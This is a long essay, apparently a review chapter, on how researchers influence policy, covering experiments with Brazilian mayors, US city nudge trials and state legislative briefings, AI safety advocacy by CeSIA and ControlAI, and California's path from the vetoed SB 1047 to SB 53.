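This exchange weakens the claim that the field has too much research, because drafting is a kind of research. The advocate's count of researchers would include a policy analyst who spends a month working out how a licensing agency would handle appeals. A more accurate complaint would be that too few researchers did this work. The reply also has less force now than in 2023, because three serious frontier AI bills are before Congress. Advocates have text to discuss, and researchers can help by finding flaws in particular clauses.

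### A 45-minute session for Brazilian mayors

If officials mainly lack information, telling them about research should be enough to change what they do. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) tested this in two experiments that together covered 2,150 Brazilian municipalities.

The first experiment, on beliefs, involved 764 officials, mostly mayors, from 579 municipalities. Participants guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. They were also given tickets for a lottery to win a trip to the United States, and could give some up to learn what a real study had found. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. After seeing a result, they moved their estimates about a third of the way towards it, and further when the study was large. About a quarter didn't change their estimates at all.

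The second experiment measured the effect on policy. In late 2016, Hjort and colleagues took 1,818 mayors attending a convention in Brasília and invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a session on reminder letters for taxpayers. The other 937 were not invited. An instructor explained the letters and the studies of their effects for 30 minutes, then took questions for 15. Mayors left with a short written summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities and asked whether they sent reminders.

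Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended. They may have been keener on new policies than the mayors who stayed away, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. The researchers instead compared all the mayors they had invited with those they hadn't, and scaled up the difference to account for the low attendance. They estimated that attending raised the chance that a municipality used reminders by 10.3 percentage points, from a base of about 32%. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 21 points (standard error 5.3). Averaged over all the invited mayors, including those who didn't attend, the effect was about 4 points.

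This result supports the case for more outreach, since a single session, with no lasting relationship, probably changed what some governments did more than a year later. It also supports doing foundational work separately from outreach, because the studies of reminder letters were done elsewhere, including in Peru and Minnesota, without these mayors' involvement. But the researchers used their knowledge of officials' needs to choose what to present. They had learned from focus groups and surveys that mayors wanted more tax revenue, and they deliberately chose a policy that was cheap, easy and uncontroversial.

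AI policy lacks most of these advantages. A Brazilian mayor can order reminder letters without much help, whereas a US official who supports compulsory testing needs Congress, a budget and an agency. The instructor could also say that letters had raised tax compliance by about 12%, but nobody has a comparable figure for how much harm AI licensing would prevent.

Hjort and colleagues couldn't rule out that a recommendation without evidence would have worked just as well. If so, outreach might spread a bad AI proposal as effectively as a good one.

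### Cities that ignored their own results

Close contact with officials doesn't guarantee that they will act on a result. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team between 2015 and 2019. The team specialises in "nudges", small changes in wording or presentation that affect what people do. A typical trial tested whether a clearer letter would persuade more people to pay an overdue bill.

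City staff worked very closely with the team. They designed the letters and emails together, and the staff dealt with legal and political objections before each trial, tested the messages on their own residents and received a short, plain report. Yet the cities later used the new version in only 20 of the 73 cases (27%). DellaVigna and colleagues compared the trials that led to adoption with the rest.

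| Comparison between trials | Adoption rates |
|---|---|
| No benefit, against a statistically significant benefit | 25% and 30% |
| Smallest third of effects, against the largest third | 17% and 38% |
| City's original staff gone, against at least one still there | 19% and 33% |
| New message, against a message the city already sent | 12% and 67% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. When a city already sent a letter every year, somebody had the job of sending it and only had to change the words, but nobody had the job of resending a letter created for the trial. The cost of paper and postage doesn't explain the gap, which was just as large for emails and remained when the researchers compared trials within the same city. But they didn't assign existing and new messages at random, and only 21 trials used existing ones, so some other difference between the trials may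 have contributed.

Evidence had a much clearer effect on adoption where a routine existed. Among the trials of existing messages, cities adopted 90% of those with a statistically significant benefit and 45% of the others.

This gives some support to the view that contact is essential. The best predictor was whether the city already sent such a letter, which a researcher could have learned by asking the city. Outsiders badly underestimated its importance. Before seeing the results, 118 forecasters, mostly researchers, predicted on average that existing messages would have an 11-point advantage, but the true figure was 55. Government workers came closer, guessing 22 points on average, though there were only 14 of them. So officials may have a better sense of what will block a proposal, but they can be wrong too.

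The researchers also asked city officials what would help them adopt a successful nudge. Officials said it would help most if decision-makers made it a priority, and rated stronger evidence and reminders as the least helpful. Researchers who followed this advice would spend less effort refining their findings and more persuading the person who sets a department's priorities. That supports more outreach, as long as it reaches someone senior, because a policy analyst who likes the paper may not have the authority to act on it.

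The closest AI parallel is the requirement to report large training runs, which the Commerce Department assigned to a bureau that already surveyed manufacturers. Creating a new inspection agency would be more like sending a new letter. The parallel is limited because the cities had dealt with political objections in advance, whereas the reporting requirement ended when a new president revoked it. The study of cities therefore can't show how a policy could survive a change of government.

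### Answering questions from Congress

Max Crowley, Taylor Scott and colleagues tested their programme, the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, which asks congressional offices about their priorities, finds suitable researchers and helps those researchers respond quickly. The researchers may discuss the evidence on a bill or a federal programme but may not lobby for one. In *Helping Congress get the most from research* (2021), Crowley describes the aim as building a bridge between researchers and policymakers.

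*Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* describes a pilot that matched researchers with ten offices, which made 79 separate requests for briefs, speakers or analysis. Each office made about one request a month over the pilot's 230 days. The most common requests were for reviews of ways to prevent a problem (37%) and summaries of its causes (23%), according to *Bridging Public Health Research and State-Level Policy*. The offices clearly had some interest in research. But the pilot had no control group, and Crowley and Scott did not think it showed that the programme had improved the use of research in legislation, as they explain in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (Issues in Science and Technology).

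They then ran what they believe was the first randomised trial aimed at improving the use of research in Congress. The trial focused on child and family policy and assigned 96 offices to the programme or a control group. Afterwards, staff in the programme offices placed more value on research for understanding issues than staff in the control group did. Bills introduced by the programme offices also contained more language about research.

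This is the most direct evidence that contact helps, because the programme gave offices access to people as well as documents. It especially supports the view that researchers should find out what officials need before offering anything. But the people who built the programme also ran the trial, and no third group received only written summaries, so the trial can't separate the effect of meeting a researcher from that of getting a quick, relevant answer.

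A bill can contain more research language without research having changed what the bill would do. Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues (2024), in *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence based policymaking*, studied legislative staff and the scientists who spend a year working alongside them. They found that Congress uses science mostly to support positions members already hold, and less often to develop new policies. An office might use a researcher's help to find a better citation for a bill it was going to introduce anyway. Measured by the wording of bills, this symbolic use would still count as a success.

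A similar service for AI would have less to offer. A researcher asked how to prevent child abuse can look up programmes that others have tested, sometimes in several trials, while one asked how to prevent a dangerous AI release can describe proposals and perhaps some early experience with them. The rule against lobbying would also frustrate advocates, who want to get particular laws passed. But an office that doesn't know what a data centre is could use this kind of help, and might trust it more because the researcher isn't asking for a vote.

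### Many activities, few evaluations

These experiments are unusual because most organisations that bring researchers and officials together never measure the effect. For *What works to promote research-policy engagement?* (2022), Oliver, Hopkins and colleagues searched websites, strategy documents and published evaluations for such efforts in all fields. They tried to cover Britain fully and sampled well-known organisations elsewhere. They found 513 organisations in more than 40 countries, carrying out 1,923 activities, but only 57 of the organisations had a publicly available evaluation.

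| Type of activity | Activities | With an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Disseminating research | 503 | 26 |
| Formal requests for evidence | 174 | 2 |
| Making research easier to obtain | 293 | 23 |
| Training decision-makers | 252 | 28 |
| Training researchers | 253 | 9 |
| Building partnerships | 286 | 28 |
| Strategic leadership | 257 | 4 |
| Rewarding impact | 58 | 0 |
| Creating infrastructure and posts | 245 | 21 |

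Some activities belong to more than one type, so the middle column adds up to 2,321. The 141 evaluations in the last column are 6% of that total. Even if each concerned a different activity, they would cover only 7% of the 1,923 activities. The search ended in 2020 and could find only published evaluations, so the true share may be somewhat higher.

The most popular approach was to spread research through newsletters, conferences and similar channels. Participants liked these, but in the evaluations that did exist, evaluators could show little effect on policy. Training for officials was often too academic for them to apply.

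In *What works to promote academic-policy engagement?* (2022), a summary for the UK civil service blog Government Science and Engineering, Oliver's team says there is no evidence that the huge growth in engagement has led decision-makers to use more evidence. Hardly anyone has checked, so this doesn't show that engagement fails. The team also expects some harm, and ANZSOG, the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, lists wasted time and lost goodwill among the likely harms. But the team inferred these harms and did not measure them.

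In *The Capabilities in Academic Policy Engagement (CAPE) programme in England*, Mäkelä, Boaz and Oliver (2025) evaluated a large programme and still found little evidence of what works or for whom. That programme alone received £3.9 million from Research England, a public funder, and another £6 million from universities.

The review doesn't strongly support any of the three views. People who consider contact essential can't point to many activities that have been shown to work, and those who want more outreach can't show that the usual kinds are worthwhile. The review barely tests the view that foundational work can do without officials, because Oliver and colleagues studied activities meant to connect research with policy and did not compare research that involved officials with research that didn't.

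### A crowded field

More outreach can also make each attempt less useful. The Institute for Government attributes the overlapping offers that confuse British officials partly to competition between universities, though it considers the growth of outreach good overall. It also warns that some outreach exists mainly to raise the profile of a researcher or university, and promotes work that officials may not need.

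The report borrows the phrase "rudderless mass of activity" from Oliver and colleagues, so it isn't wholly independent support for their conclusion. But it adds that the civil service hasn't always kept pace with universities. If a department has only one analyst who can read AI papers, a briefing from a fifth university leaves that analyst less time for the other four.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to move large numbers of AI researchers into outreach. Telling an office that whistleblower laws don't protect AI workers is very useful the first time but a nuisance by the tenth. Offices in Washington seem to have been far from that point in 2025, if the advocate's meetings were typical. They may be closer now that AI safety is a prominent issue in Congress, but nobody appears to have measured how many AI groups contact the same offices.

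The institute recommends more coordination, with clear points of contact and fewer overlapping schemes. Britain already has the Universities Policy Engagement Network, with more than 120 member institutions and £5.9 million from Research England. A university group with a paper on testing AI models could ask the network which officials are working on the subject before setting up its own programme.

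## How do briefings and private advice work?

A briefing may be a single meeting, or it may begin a relationship in which an official seeks a researcher's advice for years. *The invisible side of AI governance* (Charbel-Raphael, 2026) describes how to turn a single meeting into such a relationship. Charbel-Raphael co-founded the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and estimates that about 70% of its work is private, mainly memos and letters that each go to a single policymaker. Such insider work relies on trusted private contact with officials, while outsider work uses the press, campaigns and public statements.

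### From the first meeting to the phone call

The first step is to find the official responsible for the subject, often an adviser rather than a minister. Charbel-Raphael thinks that only three or four people in the executive branch may matter, and that they all know each other. The French President's office sets the broad direction, including what an international AI summit will discuss. The Prime Minister's office and a few ministries decide what France's AI safety institute does and what France asks for at the G7. A researcher with a better way to run the institute's tests should therefore look for the adviser who covers the institute rather than a member of parliament, who has little say over it.

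Publishing a paper and posting about it seldom reaches policymakers. When CeSIA studied its LinkedIn account, it found that most of its likes came from people in the AI safety community, and that it had reached policymakers on LinkedIn only through direct messages.

Charbel-Raphael describes three ways a researcher can behave in a meeting with an official. The "bazooka" delivers prepared talking points regardless of what the official needs, as if there will never be another chance. The "useful assistant" listens, finds out what the official is working on that month and helps with it, even if it is not the researcher's main concern. The "advisor" is someone the official already trusts and calls for help. Charbel-Raphael started out using the bazooka approach and now thinks it is a mistake with senior advisers but acceptable with legislators, because there are hundreds of them.

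An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a blunt pitch wins over 10% of listeners and annoys 30% so much that they refuse to meet again. A campaigner who gives it to 600 legislators gains 60 supporters and can manage without the 180 who refuse. A campaigner who gives it to four advisers has a 66% chance of winning over none of them (0.9⁴) and a 76% chance of losing at least one (1 − 0.7⁴). Any adviser who is lost may then warn the others.

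After the first meeting, a helpful researcher sends the official a short note on a problem the official has now. For example, an adviser might have to propose a sentence on AI and cyberattacks for a G7 statement by Thursday. The researcher cares more about AI systems escaping human control, but sends half a page with a suggested sentence, an earlier official document that used similar words, and the objection another delegation is likely to raise. Much of CeSIA's writing is meant to show officials that they can say something without political risk, because another government document already says it or because the public agrees. To reassure political advisers, CeSIA cites a poll it commissioned on "red lines" for AI, which are limits that no developer or user may cross. French supporters of red lines outnumbered opponents nine to one.

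Weeks or months later, the adviser calls with a question closer to the researcher's real concern. By then the two trust each other enough to speak more openly. Charbel-Raphael adds that the researcher must at some point explain the risks as they see them, because otherwise they are just flattering the adviser.

This takes patience, and officials may never call. Charbel-Raphael found "empirically" that being useful brings results, but doesn't say how many officials CeSIA helped or how many of them later called. The adviser may also change jobs. Charbel-Raphael accepts that access to the executive depends on who is in office that year and will probably disappear after an election. France elects its next president in 2027.

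### Two questions for AI companies

CeSIA's own example of a result comes from the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. The process has a reporting framework, under the auspices of the OECD, with a list of questions that leading AI companies answer publicly. Charbel-Raphael says CeSIA worked on the questions and made sure they also covered how companies protect whistleblowers and the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes unreasonable unless the company reduces it.

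A company without a whistleblower policy has to admit it, avoid the question or stay out of the exercise, and regulators can compare the answers, although the question does not oblige a company to protect anyone. The officials gave up very little by agreeing, because adding a question needs no statute or new agency and hardly any money. This is probably the kind of change that private advice achieves most easily, because the researcher has to be involved while the text is still a draft, and it is hard to imagine a public campaign for one more item in a questionnaire.

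In a second, similar case, a UNESCO working group was drafting a report on AI red lines. The draft covered how people use AI but not how AI systems behave. CeSIA objected and wrote a section on behaviour, which the group included.

### 140 briefings in the UK

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), chose legislators instead. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by its adviser García Martínez, describes 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. Politicians attended 126 of them, and the other 14 were with staff only. About 42% were with members of the House of Commons, 35% with members of the Lords and 22% with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

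*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes how a campaign group with no contacts in Parliament wrote to politicians it didn't know and kept writing until they answered. MPs typically have three to five staff, most of them busy with constituents' problems, so many welcomed a 45-minute session in which they could ask basic questions. García Martínez began by having the politician read a 2023 statement that AI could cause human extinction, along with the list of signatories, which included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of the main AI companies. A stranger from a campaign group who made the claim directly would have had to prove it. García Martínez then explained how developers train AI systems and why they can't fully control them.

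At each briefing, ControlAI asked the politician to sign its statement, which mentions extinction and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. Signatures were a better measure of success than praise, because politicians are polite to almost everyone. Staff and MPs had warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but by May 2025 about a third of the politicians García Martínez had met had signed.

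The first ten supporters of ControlAI's campaign were the hardest to find. The number then grew steadily to 40 or 50. After that, supporters began introducing colleagues and growth sped up. By 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 supporters, 93 of them in Westminster. lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, reports that about 48.5% of politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting.

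The campaign also led to activity in Parliament. The Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In March, a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and ControlAI says it advised on the text. In July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) named Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the Lords, as a leader of the effort. In September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill drafted by ControlAI to ban superintelligence, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

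More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence. The government declined (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills from individual members very rarely become law in Britain because Parliament gives them little time.

lgonza's evaluation compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and judged it among the fastest and most efficient. Its authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI and that some of ControlAI's staff founded, and they openly declare this conflict of interest. They put ControlAI's recruitment at 94 politicians a year, slightly ahead of the 87 MPs who backed a 2011 campaign for a referendum on EU membership. But only about 46 of ControlAI's 125 supporters were MPs, and it took 16 months to recruit them.

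The claim about efficiency is also shaky. With about three staff briefing politicians, ControlAI gained 31 supporters per person per year. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, gained 246 in five and a half years with an estimated one or two such staff, or between 22 and 45 per person per year. But climate change was a familiar subject when Zero Hour began, while almost no legislator anywhere had publicly acknowledged a risk of extinction from AI when ControlAI began.

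### When to choose parliament

Charbel-Raphael thinks ControlAI's approach makes sense in Britain and probably wouldn't in France. Nearly all British ministers sit in Parliament, and a government that loses the support of its own MPs can't pass its laws. Backbenchers can therefore force ministers to act, and some who attend a briefing this year may be ministers in three years. In France, voters elect the President directly, and the Prime Minister is usually not a member of parliament. France's main AI rules also come from the EU, so the national parliament has less to decide. If CeSIA's staff tripled, Charbel-Raphael would have a third of them brief legislators, partly because friendly MPs can ask questions in committee and give officials political cover.

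The British record supports only part of this. Backbench pressure has put superintelligence on Parliament's agenda, but by September it had not persuaded the government to support a ban. ControlAI had also spent little time with the people who could make that decision. Between late 2024 and late 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 documented ministerial meetings on AI with industry or its allies, compared with about one with ControlAI. However, ControlAI has briefed the Prime Minister's office.

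The United States requires a different approach again, because much of the contact is with staff. In about nine months, ControlAI met 18 members of Congress, and staff at more than 90 congressional offices, with the equivalent of 1.2 employees. A good American briefing therefore has to make sense when a staffer repeats it to a boss who wasn't there. García Martínez gives similar advice for Britain, recommending a few memorable points over technical detail because politicians who support a campaign have to explain why in their own words.

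### Five minutes at Evidence Week

Researchers can also brief politicians without running a campaign. At Evidence Week, which the charity Sense about Science organises in the British Parliament, teams stand at small pods and talk to whoever stops by. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative took part in 2026, presenting on how Britain could secure access to the most advanced AI systems. Wymes (2026) writes in *What Evidence Week Taught Us About Engaging with Parliament* that the team spent months preparing a script of under five minutes and then hardly used it.

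Visitors ranged from people who knew the subject well to people hearing the terms for the first time. One wanted to discuss national security and the next jobs or infrastructure, so the team was glad to have brought more people than seemed necessary, because different specialists could answer different questions. Six pods ran at once, and some people came late or not at all. One meeting moved online at short notice, and two researchers held it from a café.

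Wymes thinks the relationships that began there were the most valuable result, since people exchanged contact details at the end of many conversations. This makes Evidence Week an easy way to get a first meeting, but only if somebody follows up. It is too early to say whether any of these contacts will lead to the kind of phone call from an adviser that Charbel-Raphael describes. Research England paid for the team's place, and a group without such funding might do nearly as well by emailing the same politicians.

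### An experiment with 7,300 emails

The one large experiment on AI tested how to write that email. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. Each office received one of six versions at random. Two versions told a story, two gave expert information with a fact sheet, and two served as controls, with only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Three of the six emphasised economic and technological competition, and the other three emphasised ethics. One story was about rivalry between the US and China, and the other was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

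All the emails invited legislators to a webinar that December. Schiff and Schiff recorded whether anyone clicked on the material, registered or attended. Compared with the control, expert information raised this engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff concluded that stories worked as well as expert information but no better, and that the two framings also did equally well.

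Both figures are relative increases, so the practical effect depends on the base rate, meaning how many control offices engaged. Neither the abstract nor Schiff and Schiff's article for the London School of Economics gives that rate. The base rates in this table are invented.

| Control offices that engaged | With expert information | With a story | Extra offices per 1,000 story emails |
|---|---|---|---|
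| 1% | 1.28% | 1.34% | 3 |
| 5% | 6.4% | 6.7% | 17 |
| 20% | 25.6% | 26.8% | 68 |

An increase of 34% could therefore mean three more interested offices per thousand emails or nearly seventy. Sending an email takes almost no effort, so even three might make it worthwhile, but they would not justify spending months perfecting the story.

The experiment can show how to get an office's attention, but not whether anyone changed their mind or their vote, because clicking on a link takes a second and a member of staff may have done it. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were more responsive, as were those in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions. A researcher who emailed all 50 states would therefore tend to hear back more often from legislatures that already have the most staff.

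The emails went out a year before ChatGPT's release, when a message about AI was still a novelty. Legislators' party made no difference to how they responded to the framings, but that may have changed too. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff) describes early American AI policymaking as seemingly bipartisan and studies how such issues become partisan.

### Briefing legislators on real bills

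A stronger test of whether briefings change positions comes from outside AI. For *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) spent two years in a state legislature as an intern for its veterans caucus, a bipartisan group of members interested in former soldiers, and briefed legislators on bills they were considering. Zelizer told the Niskanen Center in *Policymakers follow informed expertise* that the state, whose name is secret, was in the South.

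The experiment covered 76 legislators and 16 bills. For each legislator, Zelizer picked four bills at random and explained them in a private meeting, with a short printed report on the current law, the problem, the proposed solution and its cost. The other twelve bills served as the comparison. All 76 legislators agreed to a meeting, and 74 met in person.

Legislators cosponsored (publicly added their names to) 13.5% of the bills Zelizer had briefed them on, compared with 8.1% of the bills in the comparison group. The effect is 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 9.6), or 67% in relative terms, which sounds much larger because the base rate is low. Across the 304 pairs of a legislator and a briefed bill, that is about 16 extra cosponsorships, or roughly one for every five meetings.

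One bill contained a drafting error, which Zelizer pointed out in the briefings. The sponsor later corrected it, but legislators who had heard about the error were still 17 points less likely to vote for the bill and 16 points less likely to cosponsor it. These estimates are rough because they come from only one bill, but they suggest that the legislators were responding to what they had learned, not just doing a visitor a favour.

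Briefings also seem to influence colleagues of the legislators who receive them. Using this experiment and a second one the following year, Zelizer estimated that sharing an office with a briefed legislator had nearly 80% as much effect as being briefed directly. This makes ControlAI's account of supporters recruiting their colleagues more believable. However, the effect appeared only on bills that reached the floor, where legislators had to vote.

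Few AI bills would be this easy to brief legislators on. Zelizer deliberately chose a subject with broad support in both parties. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans and no committee specialised in their affairs, so the briefings had little competition. Zelizer also worked for a group that legislators already trusted. An outside researcher explaining a bill on AI testing would compete with company lobbyists and might struggle to get 76 meetings. Even on veterans' bills, the information mainly persuaded legislators whose general views already inclined them to agree.

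### Who deserves the credit?

Zelizer could measure the effect because it was random who heard about which bill, and the legislature published each bill's cosponsors. Private advice normally has neither feature. A memo to one adviser leaves no public record, and the adviser may already have had the same idea or heard it from several other groups that week. Officials have little reason to reveal whose words they used, and organisations that need donors have a strong incentive to claim the words as their own.

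A briefing can seem to have influenced a report just because it came shortly before it. The day after Oxford's Evidence Week briefing, a House of Commons committee published a report on Britain's dependence on foreign technology. University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* describes the committee's conclusions as closely echoing the research presented at the event. The briefing probably came too late to shape them, because committees agree their reports before they publish them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, for example, ordered the printing of its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) eight days before publication. Unless the Oxford researchers had reached the technology committee earlier by another route, the two groups had come to similar views independently.

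A longer gap between a proposal and government action is harder to interpret. Seven months after ControlAI's allies proposed their emergency amendment to the cybersecurity bill, the government put forward its own AI clause for the same bill. Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. ControlAI's supporters may have helped by raising the subject, but that summer's incidents with AI agents could have prompted the clause without any campaign. The powers to inspect and test also differ from the shutdown powers that ControlAI's allies had proposed.

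CeSIA counts how often official documents that will change policy cite its recommendations. This is better than counting meetings, because a text has to change for the count to rise. But if CeSIA recommends a phrase that already appears in another official document, we can't tell who was responsible when the phrase appears again. The count also favours ideas that officials already find acceptable, a criticism Charbel-Raphael takes seriously.

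Charbel-Raphael lists 14 outcomes as evidence that private work matters, from the creation of a whistleblower channel at the EU's AI Office to the company safety commitments made in Seoul. Charbel-Raphael added in a later edit that CeSIA was absent from the vast majority of the private discussions involved. A colleague also objected that public pressure may have made the private work possible, and Charbel-Raphael partly agreed. The list shows that some private work was important, but not how often such work succeeds, because it leaves out the memos that officials ignored.

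Better records would help, because Britain publishes lists of ministers' meetings, which lgonza used to count them, but there is no comparable data on meetings with MPs or special advisers, the political appointees who work for ministers. Even a complete list would show only who met whom. Parliamentary committee reports are more informative. They name the witnesses and list the written evidence, so a reader can compare what each group asked for with what the committee recommended.

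Advisers could create something similar without giving up confidentiality. Before each meeting, CeSIA could record the change it wants and deposit a dated copy of the memo with a funder or university, to be opened after five years. The record would have to include failures, because two new questions in the Hiroshima framework would be a much more impressive result if CeSIA had proposed three than if it had proposed forty. If the officials also kept each draft, an evaluator could check whether a question first appeared before or after the memo arrived.

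A group that briefs hundreds of legislators could go further and choose at random whom to approach first. If it had 200 names, it could contact 100 in the spring and the rest in the autumn, then compare over the summer how many in each half had spoken about AI or signed something. As with the Brazilian mayors, the comparison should include those who turned down the invitation. Since supporters also talk to colleagues who are still waiting, the comparison would tend to understate the campaign's effect. CeSIA's three or four advisers are too few for a random comparison, so dated memos and drafts are probably the best evidence it could offer.

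## How do official advisory bodies and expert panels work?

Advisory bodies are easier to study than private memos because their membership, task and reports are usually public. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a private memo had any effect. The rules that set up an advisory body limit what its members can achieve.

### What the founding rules settle

Whoever appoints a panel's members can shape its advice. A minister who picks three known sceptics of regulation will probably receive a sceptical report, even if all three are honest. An open call with published criteria makes such an outcome harder to arrange, but it takes months.

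A panel's mandate determines which questions its experts may answer. If a government asks a panel only to summarise evidence, the panel can report that AI models are getting better at cyberattacks, but it can't recommend licences for developers. Governments that disagree about policy can often agree to a summary, because it doesn't commit them to anything.

Ministers can easily suppress advice that they don't have to publish. A duty to reply, like the one the government has to British select committees, is a stronger safeguard than a duty to publish, but it is rarer. Most expert panels have no guarantee of a response.

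A strict conflict-of-interest rule keeps out useful knowledge, because many of the people who know most about the leading models work for the companies that build them, but a loose rule gives critics a reason to distrust the advice. Panels depend on their staff because most members have other jobs, and whoever supplies the staff often prepares the agenda and the first draft. A temporary panel can finish in time for a particular bill, while a standing panel can respond to events nobody foresaw when it started.

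### California's vetoed bill

California is an unusually complete case because a failed bill there was followed by an expert report and then a law. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, SB 1047, on 7 February 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down and hire independent auditors. Bustamante, who followed the bill for the European Audiovisual Observatory, records that Wiener amended it in August on industry advice, removing a planned government division and a penalty for perjury. The Assembly passed it by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. According to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*, startups, large technology companies and several Democrats in Congress fiercely opposed it.

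Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe to act. But he objected that the bill decided which models to cover based on their cost and computing power, when smaller models might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He wanted a policy based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning evidence about where the technology was heading.

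On the same day, the Office of the Governor of California (2024) announced that three experts would help produce one: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The choice of Li to help lead the search for an alternative to SB 1047, which the governor had just vetoed, was open to criticism. Fortune (2024) reported that she had publicly opposed the bill and ran an AI startup, World Labs, that had raised $230 million.

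The working group had no statutory powers, and nobody was required to respond to its report. Scholars from the three leaders' institutions wrote the report in a personal capacity. They posted a draft in March 2025 with a feedback form and received over 60 submissions. Industry, universities and civil society each sent at least a quarter of them. The outside reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who had supported SB 1047, so the group also heard from someone who disagreed with Li about the bill.

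The final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out on 17 June 2025, less than nine months after the veto. The group declined to support or oppose any particular bill. Their main argument was that developers know far more about their models than the public does, and that past industries have abused this kind of advantage. Scientists at ExxonMobil, for example, modelled global warming fairly accurately while the company publicly stressed the uncertainty. On one index, 14 major AI developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduced risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects once in use. Under the motto "trust but verify", the group argued that companies should publish more and that outsiders should be able to check what they publish.

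### What reached the statute

Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025, and added its main transparency duties in July, about three weeks after the final report. The Senate gave the bill final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

The table compares the working group's advice with the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws. The last column shows whether SB 1047 already contained something similar.

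| Advice in the report | SB 53 | Already in SB 1047? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety practices and test results | Large developers must publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments | Largely |
| Publish how companies get training data and how people use the models | Left out | No |
| Have outsiders evaluate models, and protect independent researchers who test them | Developers must describe any use of outside evaluators, but needn't use them; no protection for researchers | Compulsory audits, but no protection for researchers |
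| Protect whistleblowers, and consider covering contractors and dangers that break no law | Covers employees who manage severe risks, even where the danger breaks no law; contractors left out | Yes |
| Make developers report harmful incidents, and let users report them | Developers must report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk; the public may report too | Yes for developers |
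| Don't rely on computing power alone, avoid ordinary measures of company size, and keep thresholds up to date | Covers models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties for developers with revenue over $500 million; yearly review | Computing power and cost, with yearly updates |

In its findings for SB 53, the legislature praises the working group's "sound principles" and copies several sentences from its report almost word for word. The report lists whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as "key instruments to increase transparency". The legislature repeats that sentence but omits third-party evaluations, which the law itself also leaves out, so the drafters apparently read the advice closely and rejected part of it.

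The group's influence also shows in the yearly review of thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues suggested judging a threshold by how early a developer can know it applies, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider very similar points when it reviews the law's definitions. However, the department can only recommend that the legislature change them, whereas SB 1047 would have let an agency update the threshold by regulation.

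Legislators mostly went against the report's advice on the threshold. A developer's basic duties under SB 53 depend on computing power alone. The extra duties depend on revenue, although the report had warned that the usual measures of company size work badly in AI because a small firm can build an influential model.

### Would California have passed the law anyway?

The report was not the only source of SB 53, because much of the law came from SB 1047. The vetoed bill already included whistleblower protection, incident reports and a plan for a public computing cluster. Two of the three advocacy groups that the California Legislature lists as sponsors of SB 53, Encode and Economic Security California Action, had also sponsored SB 1047. Bommasani and colleagues also noted that legislators in New York and Illinois were already considering bills to make developers publish safety plans.

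Newsom's stated reasons for the veto don't explain the change either. SB 53 still selects models by computing power and still ignores whether a model is used in a high-risk setting such as a hospital. The biggest change was in companies' obligations. SB 1047 would have required audits and the ability to shut a model down, while SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents. The largest penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, and according to the bill's findings, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily.

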